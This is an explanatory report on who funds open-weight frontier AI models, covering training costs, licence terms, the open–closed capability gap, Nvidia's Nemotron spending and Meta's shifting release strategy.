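# Who can pay for open-weight frontier AI models, and the case for national programmes

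## What open-weight frontier models are, what they cost and who makes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the prominent ones are language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI make many of the strongest, and American and French organisations make others. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude, run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and a near-frontier model trails by some months. An organisation that publishes the weights of a frontier model gives away something that, by most estimates, cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train.

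### From closed to fully open

A language model consists of a fixed design and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The design determines how the weights combine with an input to produce an output, and the weights store what the model has learned. They start out random. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, split into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each next token. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Reflection AI, an American start-up, trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

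This stage, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a piece of text. Post-training makes it useful. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed. Every answer takes time on specialised chips, so the cost of inference grows with use, whereas a developer pays for training once per model. Many recent designs reduce the cost of inference by using only part of the model at a time. Beam, for example, has 501 billion weights but uses 23 billion for any one token, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

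*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who builds and uses open language models, counts a model as open-weight if its weights are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, regardless of the licence or what else the maker has disclosed. With the weights alone, a company can run a model on its own machines and adapt it by further training (fine-tuning), but it cannot inspect what went into the model or rebuild it from scratch. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The standard example is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

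Many releases fall somewhere between. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report alongside K3's weights. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection supplied code templates for fine-tuning Beam, tools for measuring how a change affects the model's safety guardrails, and compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. Developers are usually least willing to release training data, and sometimes they have no right to publish it. Beam's training set, for example, included private collections that Reflection had licensed. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that public availability does not necessarily imply meaningful openness.

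### What the licences allow

Two standard software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell a model, even in competition with its maker, provided they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Reflection chose for Beam, also explicitly grants patent rights.

Other makers write their own terms. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected only a handful of its rivals. The Chinese company Baichuan barred commercial use of an early model. Moonshot's licence for K3 restricts companies that sell access to models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* sets out the terms. A business that gives third parties access to a model for inference or fine-tuning must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its yearly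 revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million. Products that only embed the model in a feature are exempt, as are services that pass requests on to another host. Commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also meet a branding requirement.

Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. They read the licence as letting a company run K3 internally without paying, but requiring nearly anyone who wants to sell it as a service to strike a deal, probably one that shares revenue. Weights under such a licence are still open in that anyone can download them, but they are no longer free to the firms best placed to make money from them.

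### Where the money goes when weights are free

Moonshot's clause addresses the developer's cost disadvantage against rival hosts. Suppose the computing needed to produce a million tokens costs *c*, training the model costs *F*, and the developer sells *Q* million tokens over the model's life. The developer breaks even at a price of *c* + *F*/*Q* per million tokens. A rival host that has downloaded the weights breaks even at *c*, because it never paid for training.

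A developer that spends $100 million on training and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens needs to earn $1 per million tokens on top of its computing costs to recover that cost. If other hosts take half the business, it needs $2 per million on the remaining half, while those hosts undercut one another and push the market price down towards *c*.

Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A developer that released its model under a permissive licence has no claim on the income a host earns from running it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue.

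Prices support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to iFeng's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report on open models. GLM-5.2 beat the more expensive model on a test of web-page design, but that is little evidence of how it would do on harder work. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, the average price of a paid token fell by 83% between January and November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which cites CNBC. That average includes both open and closed models, so competition among hosts explains only an unknown part of the fall.

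Prices for the largest models are also less closely tied to the cost of computing. Few firms own enough chips to serve K3's 2.8 trillion weights well, and its licence requires most of them to get Moonshot's consent. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than three times the price of GLM-5.2.

Companies that host an open-weight model also help its developer by supplying computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its own capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes the release of the weights as a way to use other companies' computers to spread the model. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* that opening a model is a strong way to spread it but does not amount to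 "a complete business model".

### What a model costs to train

Developers seldom publish what they spend on training, so the dollar figures for frontier runs come from outside estimates. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, lists estimates for OpenAI's models: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and around $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. These numbers need wide margins of error, because Grogan takes them from others and uses them to argue that such spending no longer buys an advantage. He also cites academic work that found the cost of frontier runs growing about 2.4-fold a year. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4.5, the largest runs would cost a little over $2 billion at the end of 2026.

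That extrapolation could easily be wrong. It would be too low if Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was right in 2024 when he forecast that single training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025–2026. It could also be too high, since OpenAI used less pre-training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and put more effort into post-training. The evidence allows only a rough estimate of several hundred million to a few billion dollars.

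Near-frontier open models have cost much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, which is a rough proxy for cost. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it estimates between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴, roughly a tenth as many or less. Kimi K3 presumably took considerably more than its predecessors because it is so large.

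Developers pay for more than the final pre-training run. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is about seven million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, for one stage of training a mid-sized model. Reflection said that scores were still rising when the run ended, which gives it a reason to spend more next time.

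The cost of a model should also include failed and exploratory experiments, but the best-known low figure in the field leaves them out. Grogan puts the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in January 2025, at under $6 million. That number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, R1's base model, where the company priced the chip-hours of the final run and stated that it had excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat a known recipe, but a poor guide to the cost of finding one.

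The most useful evidence of what a whole year of research costs is the financial commitments of companies near the frontier. Reflection has raised about $4.7 billion and signed computing contracts worth more than $7 billion that run to 2029, Mynavi News reports, which works out at between $2 billion and $3 billion a year. DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan (some $21 billion) during 2026, and OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that the largest share will go into its own data centres. Both sums also pay for inference, and data centres last for years, so neither is strictly a research budget, but they suggest that an organisation hoping to release near-frontier models year after year should plan to spend billions of dollars. Closed developers at the frontier train larger models and presumably run more experiments, so they must spend more than Reflection, but how much more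 is a guess.

### How far open models trail closed ones

What that money buys depends on the capability gap, meaning how many months the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. For each day in the period, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the model then leading was not clearly better. For example, if the best open model on 1 May is level with the model that led until 1 January but clearly worse than the successor released on 1 January, the gap for 1 May is four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled test results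 and treats the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's own score has to be the higher one. In points, the gap averaged eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later estimates are similar. Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, chose tests suited to each period of AI development and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began that period. For the current period, which centres on agents that carry out long tasks, they found a lag of 4.8 months in one comparison and six in another. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who writes about language models, measures how long before each open model's release a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed version of an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial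 Analysis. His lags are mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on his list at 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when it came out.

Raschka's method measures the gap when it is smallest. The gap shrinks on the day a new open model is released, then grows until the next one. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed model it had matched. Epoch AI's daily average includes the weeks between releases, which is one reason to prefer it as the general figure.

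All of these measurements rest largely on public tests, which developers can train towards. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so four months may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

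The gap also depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 36.8 without tools and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3, but both score about 64 when they can search and run code, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. An October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Four months is a sound figure for performance on public tests, but six to eight is probably closer for work that does not resemble those tests.

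### The main families in December 2026

A model's sponsor is the organisation that pays for its training and releases its weights. Most discussion of near-frontier open models is about twelve model families.

| Family | Maker | Country | Type of sponsor | Licence | Latest open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | China | Start-up | Custom (K3): larger hosts need an agreement | K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
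| GLM | Z.ai | China | Specialist AI company | Unrestricted (GLM-5) | GLM-5.3, by August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | Start-up | Unrestricted (V3.2) | V4.1 Flash, updated October 2026 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | China | Large technology company | Unrestricted (Qwen3) | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | China | Large technology company | MIT (V2-Flash) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 |
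| Mistral | Mistral AI | France | Start-up | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | United States | Chip maker | Nvidia's own | Nemotron 3 Super, by March 2026 |
| Muse | Meta | United States | Large technology company | Unconfirmed | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |
| Gemma | Google | United States | Large technology company | Unconfirmed | Gemma 4, April 2026 |
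| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | Closed frontier developer | Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | United States | Start-up | Apache 2.0 | Beam 1.0, October 2026 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | United States | Non-profit institute | Apache 2.0 | Olmo 3, November 2025 |

If a licence entry names a version in brackets, the terms apply to that version. The label "unrestricted" is Epoch AI's. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 as restricted in use, which needs checking against Google's own terms. The entries for Mistral, Nemotron, Gemma, gpt-oss and OLMo stop at spring 2026, and newer versions may well have replaced them. The source for the MiMo release is SiliconANGLE's "Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family" (September 2026), and the source for the Muse release is the Hindustan Times's "Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched"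 (August 2026).

Beam is the newest family. Reflection announced it on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face on 16 October, as Deutscher reported that day. Beam is roughly level with GLM-5.2 on coding tests and well behind Kimi K3 on one of them, Terminal Bench (80.1 against 88.3). Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. It is the world's largest open model by number of parameters, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Amazon released its first open-weight model at about the same time.

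A model's family name does not guarantee that its weights are open. Meta launched Muse Spark in April and offers it only as a service. In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such promise for the Max series. Three months later it sold a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription without announcing any plan to release its weights.

Eleven of the twelve sponsors are companies, and most of them have something else to sell or investors to satisfy. The twelfth is a non-profit institute, and no government is on the list. Staying within a few months of the frontier is expensive, and those who train the models receive little of the revenue that free weights generate. This raises the questions of who will pay for the next generations of open-weight models and whether states should contribute.

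## The case that chip makers will pay

A developer that publishes its model's weights struggles to earn back the cost of training, because rival hosts can undercut its price. But lower prices can raise a chip maker's sales, because every host has to buy or rent chips, whichever one wins the customer. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, is the obvious candidate to pay, and it already trains and gives away its own models.

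### How free models sell chips

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap petrol helps to sell cars. AI models and AI chips are complements because neither is of any use without the other. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) argues that open models "activate demand across the entire stack" because they make it cheaper for firms to start using AI and let them adapt a model to their own work. Those firms then generate more tokens, which require more chips, power and data centres. Fortune (2026) also linked wider adoption to chip sales when a group of technology companies called for American open-weight models in July 2026.

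In an invented example, a closed developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $2 of that on computing, of which $1 goes to the chip maker. Customers buy a trillion tokens a month, so they pay $10 million and the chip maker gets $1 million. Then somebody releases an open-weight model of similar quality, and competition among hosts lowers the price to $2.50 per million tokens, while the chip maker still gets $1. If customers now buy four trillion tokens, they still spend $10 million, but the chip maker gets $4 million. If they buy only 1.5 trillion, their spending falls to $3.75 million, but the chip maker still gets $1.5 million. The chip maker therefore gains whenever use grows, while model developers as a group lose income unless use grows faster than prices fall.

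Nvidia has a second reason to dislike the closed developer's markup. It keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs (its gross margin), so it already charges a large markup on its chips, and the closed developer adds another. Each markup raises the final price and reduces the other company's sales. Nvidia cannot make OpenAI charge less, but it can help supply a free competitor.

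The example overstates the chip maker's gain because it ignores what the closed developer did with the other $8 million. Closed developers spend heavily on chips to train their next models. If the developer in the example had spent $3 million of its margin on them, the chip maker would have earned $4 million a month both before and after the open release. With any smaller rise in use, it would have earned less than before. Nvidia therefore gains most if free models reach people who would otherwise have bought little or no AI, or would have run it on another company's chips, and least if they take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument is stronger now that inference has, according to the annual review, overtaken training as the largest use of computing, because the volume of tokens matters more to Nvidia than it did.

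### Nvidia's open-model programme

Nvidia calls its open-weight language models Nemotron. The third generation includes Nano with 30 billion weights, Super with roughly 100 billion and Ultra with around 500 billion, according to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* gives 128 billion for Super, which was Nvidia's most capable open model when it came out in March 2026. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, writes in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that Nvidia also releases the training code and all the data it legally can, which makes Nemotron nearly fully open.

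The models are popular but not the best. Briski reported in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, on Nvidia's own blog, that users had downloaded them more than 45 million times from Hugging Face by March 2026. That count includes repeat downloads, so the number of users is lower. The best open models are Chinese, and Kimi K3 is more than five times the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

In March 2026 WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. WIRED found the number in a 2025 financial filing, according to Jon Keegan of Sherwood News, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans in interviews, according to The Decoder. The same figure appears in Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 October 2025, in a note on its contracts to rent computing from cloud companies. Nvidia expected to pay $1 billion by January 2026, then $6 billion, $6 billion, $5 billion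 and $4 billion in the next four fiscal years, and $4 billion after that. The note gives the purpose as "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings" (DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own computing service) and does not mention open models.

So the $26 billion is probably Nvidia's whole cloud bill, and Nemotron accounts for part of it. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in remarks that Jon Peddie Research quotes that cloud agreements and data-centre leases support all of the company's research, from designing chips to developing open models. By then the cloud agreements had reached $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

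Cloud rental is also only part of what Nvidia spends on research. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development, and it expected to begin leases worth a further $32.4 billion, mostly for research data centres. The open models could therefore cost well below $5.2 billion a year, or conceivably more. No better public figure exists, so any estimate has to start from that figure.

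Nvidia also launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of model builders who share data, expertise and computing power, at its GTC conference in March 2026. Their first project is a base model (one that has only been pre-trained), which Nvidia is developing with the French start-up Mistral AI. Other members contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for post-training. Nvidia intends to release the model openly and build the next Nemotron generation on it. Briski does not explain how the members divide the cost, which would help show whether a consortium could replace a single rich sponsor.

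The largest single outlay is Nvidia's $12.93bn purchase of Hugging Face (The Next Web, "Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open", September 2026). In its results on 17 November, Nvidia still described the deal as an agreement to acquire, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia says it wants to make AI more open and accessible, as the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reported. The purchase also makes commercial sense. Most developers of open weights publish them on Hugging Face, so its owner could make sure that new models run well on Nvidia chips from the first day. Makers of rival chips would have reason to worry about this even if the site stayed open to everyone.

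Nvidia also buys shares in model developers. In the quarter to April 2026 it put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds. It said some of the companies are AI model makers that may use its chips through cloud providers, but did not name them in that passage, so it is unclear how much went to open-weight developers. Some of this money returns to Nvidia, because start-ups that train near-frontier models, such as its customer Reflection, spend much of what they raise on computing.

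### What Nvidia needs to earn back

The $26 billion programme costs $5.2 billion a year over five years. That is about 1.4% of Nvidia's revenue, which was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about $385 billion a year at that pace. With a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia needs about $6.9 billion of extra sales each year to cover the programme ($5.2 billion ÷ 0.75), or 1.8% of revenue.

As Nvidia grows, the extra sales become a smaller share of its revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%. At that pace the extra sales are 1.5% of revenue, or five to six days of revenue. A year earlier, when Nvidia disclosed the $26 billion, they would have been 3%.

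On these numbers, Nvidia can easily afford the programme, and a small effect on sales would justify it. The numbers are no evidence that the effect exists, and Nvidia's accounts are unlikely ever to reveal it. To justify the programme, the company needs about $1.7 billion of extra sales a quarter. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 as $130 billion plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion either way. Nobody could pick out an extra $1.7 billion within that range, especially when sales have doubled within a year.

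The calculation also depends on Nemotron bringing Nvidia sales it would not otherwise have made. If a company runs Nemotron on Nvidia chips instead of running Alibaba's Qwen on them, Nvidia sells no extra chips. This may be true of many Nemotron users, because Chinese developers already give away models that are at least as strong. The table shows how much chip demand Nemotron would have to account for if only part of that demand were new.

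| Share of Nemotron-related chip sales that is new | Nemotron-related sales needed each year | Share of Nvidia's revenue at the October 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.9 billion | 1.5% |
| 50% | $13.9 billion | 3% |
| 25% | $27.7 billion | 6% |
| 10% | $69.3 billion | 15% |

The programme probably pays for itself if half of the sales are new. If only a tenth are, Nemotron would have to account for 15% of Nvidia's sales to break even. That looks out of reach, because Nemotron is one of about a dozen open model families, which together handle roughly a third of AI use.

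Including the price of Hugging Face, spread over five years, adds $2.6 billion a year and raises the break-even to about $10.4 billion, or 2.2% of revenue. But Nvidia gets back part of its rental payments, because the cloud companies buy its chips. Its engineers also learn how their hardware behaves by training large models on it, which would be useful even if nobody downloaded the models. Kress's remark suggests that the company does not separate the two purposes.

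### Whether AMD, Intel and Huawei would do the same

Nvidia can recover the cost of releasing a free model partly because it sells most AI chips. A free model can run on any maker's hardware, so a release that makes AI cheaper raises demand for every maker's chips. Suppose the release increases worldwide spending on AI chips by *D*. A maker with market share *s* and gross margin *g* gains *s* × *g* × *D* in gross profit, so it recovers a cost of *F* when *D* = *F*/(*s* × *g*).

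At the same cost of $5.2 billion a year, a company with 80% of the market and a 75% margin, roughly Nvidia's position, breaks even once the release adds $8.7 billion a year to the market. For a company with 5% of the market and a 50% margin, the release has to add $208 billion a year, nearly half of Nvidia's current data-centre sales. The market shares and the smaller company's margin are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would close the gap. The smaller company is better off letting Nvidia pay for the model and spending its own money on making that model run well on its chips.

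AMD and Intel, the two American rivals, are in the second company's position. AMD has released fully open models, but they have been small. Instella, from 2025, has 3 billion weights. A model of that size costs very little and shows that developers can train on AMD hardware. Intel sells processors for personal computers, so it gains from small open models that people run at home or at work, but that gives it no reason to pay for near-frontier ones.

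Huawei has a stronger motive, at least within China. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of the country, and Nvidia's forecast includes no data-centre computing revenue from it. A Chinese chip maker can therefore hope to capture much of any new demand there. Huawei published the weights of some of its Pangu models in 2025. But it has little need to sponsor frontier models, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba already supply them. Like AMD, Huawei can spend less by adapting models that others have paid for.

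Nvidia also has a defensive reason to pay. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, it warned investors that open-source models could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy them on competitors' platforms. If the best free models come from companies that tune them for Chinese chips, users may switch to those chips. The Decoder interprets Nvidia's spending as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia hardware.

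### Nvidia's customers sell closed models

Nvidia depends on a few very large buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Direct customers are mostly cloud companies and the firms that assemble servers, but much of the demand comes from closed developers. The annual review lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that build on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. Keegan points out that Nvidia could end up competing with some of its biggest AI customers if it builds large models of its own.

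Nvidia has more money tied up with those customers than with Nemotron. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it had already signed a letter of intent that gave it an opportunity to invest in OpenAI. By the quarter to July 2026 it had also committed credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak. Credit support is a promise to cover someone else's obligations and may never cost Nvidia anything, so it isn't comparable to $26 billion of spending. Still, Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI gives it good reason not to release a free model that destroys OpenAI's income.

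Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, denies that there is a conflict. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he said at GTC. "It's proprietary and open." That fairly describes Nvidia's interest, but it implies a limit on what the company will pay for. Nvidia profits when open models are good enough to bring in new users, but may lose if they become good enough to replace GPT or Claude. There is no evidence that it holds Nemotron back, but it has an interest in releasing capable, efficient models some way behind the frontier, as it has done so far.

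Nvidia's customers outside the big cloud companies give it a reason to pay for open models. In the October 2026 quarter, its sales to large cloud and internet companies grew 71% over the year to $60.1 billion, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises grew 195% to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Many of these smaller buyers want to run models on their own machines, which they can do only with open weights. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so Nvidia is safer with thousands of smaller customers than with a few very large ones.

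Governments are the most promising group. Nvidia's sales for sovereign AI, its term for national computing projects, more than tripled in the fiscal year to January 2026 and passed $30 billion. Nvidia is building national AI infrastructure in Japan with the government and industry, and reports that leading companies and research institutions there are creating specialised models from Nemotron. If Nemotron were responsible for a quarter of sovereign sales, those sales would cover the whole $5.2 billion a year. It is unknown how many of those governments would have bought the chips without Nemotron.

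### A programme that one company can end

Lambert, in Interconnects, expects open-source AI to depend increasingly on Nvidia's money, and he thinks that money has to produce returns within a few years. For open models to keep pace with closed ones for decades, the returns would also have to be in proportion to what OpenAI and Anthropic earn by selling access to their models. He thinks it more likely that open models will end up doing specialised work, such as running agents that handle one company's repetitive tasks on its private data, while closed models keep the most valuable markets. Nvidia could still profit, since small models also need chips. Its interest in selling chips is therefore a stronger reason to expect useful open models than near-frontier ones.

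Nvidia has not promised another release. Its $26 billion commitment is to rent computing capacity, and it shrinks if that capacity is reduced or terminated, or if the cloud companies sell it to others. If chip sales slumped or its strategy changed, Nvidia could end the programme without breaking any contract.

The programme nearly lost its most prominent supporter in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned on 12 November after disclosures about his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Six days later it reinstated him, after President Trump lobbied the directors.

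The episode had no visible effect on the open-model programme. Nvidia listed the agreement to buy Hugging Face in the results it published on 17 November, when Kress was interim chief executive. Kress had also named Nemotron among the company's research priorities in August. But eleven days is too short a time to show what a different leader would have done with the budget. The board's investigation continues, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026), and Senate Democrats have promised their own.

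The scandal also added to pressure for tighter controls on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, and that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. They also report that Congress may use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. These measures concern chips and access to them, so Nvidia remains free to publish weights.

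Restrictions on chip sales shrink the market in which a release can pay for itself. Customers based in China provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 and 6% a year later. Nvidia cannot confine an open model to the countries where it may sell chips, and every download that runs on a Huawei chip adds to Huawei's sales at Nvidia's expense.

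## Why large technology companies and start-ups release weights, and why they stop

Nvidia gains when anyone runs a free model, because running it takes chips. Most other sponsors have no product that benefits so reliably from free weights. Some make money from advertising or cloud services. Others sell access to their models, so they give away their main product whenever they release a model's weights.

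### What a release costs and what it brings in

A company that publishes a model loses paying customers to free copies and cheaper hosts. A small developer has few such customers to lose. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions and usage at the current rate, passed $200 million in April 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *Open-Weight LLM Startups*. If all those customers had left, the company would have lost annual revenue equal to about a tenth of the roughly $2 billion it raised from investors that spring. A company that earns billions from closed models has far more revenue to lose, so the strongest developers have the least reason to publish their best work.

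Releasing weights can weaken a competitor. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on selling tokens. Lambert argues in Interconnects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would grow much more slowly if Meta gave away a model as strong as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta would give up little revenue, because it only began charging businesses for a model in July 2026.

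A free model can also bring customers to the sponsor's other services. Alibaba owns China's leading cloud-computing business, and a firm that adopts Qwen may rent Alibaba's machines to run it. The firm could also rent machines elsewhere, so a release benefits a cloud company most when, as with a chip maker, it has a large share of its market.

Openness may help with hiring, because many researchers want others to see and use their work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing attracted talented people and that a closed model would give only a temporary lead. City AM's *Meta's Llama* calls Llama a recruitment magnet and says outside developers improved the models at no cost to Meta. It also reports that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, so openness was evidently not enough to attract the people Meta most wanted.

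Releasing weights brings attention to a little-known developer. According to Graham and Xu, Moonshot kept its first model, Kimi 1, closed, and decided to release the weights of later versions because the response was so poor. They add that some firms refuse to send confidential data to a Chinese company. Those firms can still run an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines.

Developers can also sell services for the free model, such as adapting it to a customer's data or hosting it, but rival hosts keep hosting prices low.

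### Meta opens, closes and reopens

Meta helped to popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, when it trailed OpenAI and had no model sales to protect. City AM reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024 that if giving AI away became irresponsible, "then we won't".

Money explains Meta's later retreat from releasing weights better than responsibility does. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did badly. The Decoder reported that its Maverick and Scout versions scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise some of its published scores, and the version users could download performed worse. City AM reported that Meta planned to spend $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that investors were impatient for a return.

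Meta set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and started again. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 52 on the index and ranked among the top five models. Meta did not release the weights. *Life After Llama* interprets the decision as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). But Meta's next step, in July, was to sell access to Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge for comparable models, Quartz (2026) reported.

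Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger Muse model and compressed it to under 20 gigabytes of memory so that it runs on a good home computer, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, after using its own licences for all its earlier open models. On its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Glimmer alongside Kimi K2.5, which scored 36, and gave Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 57.

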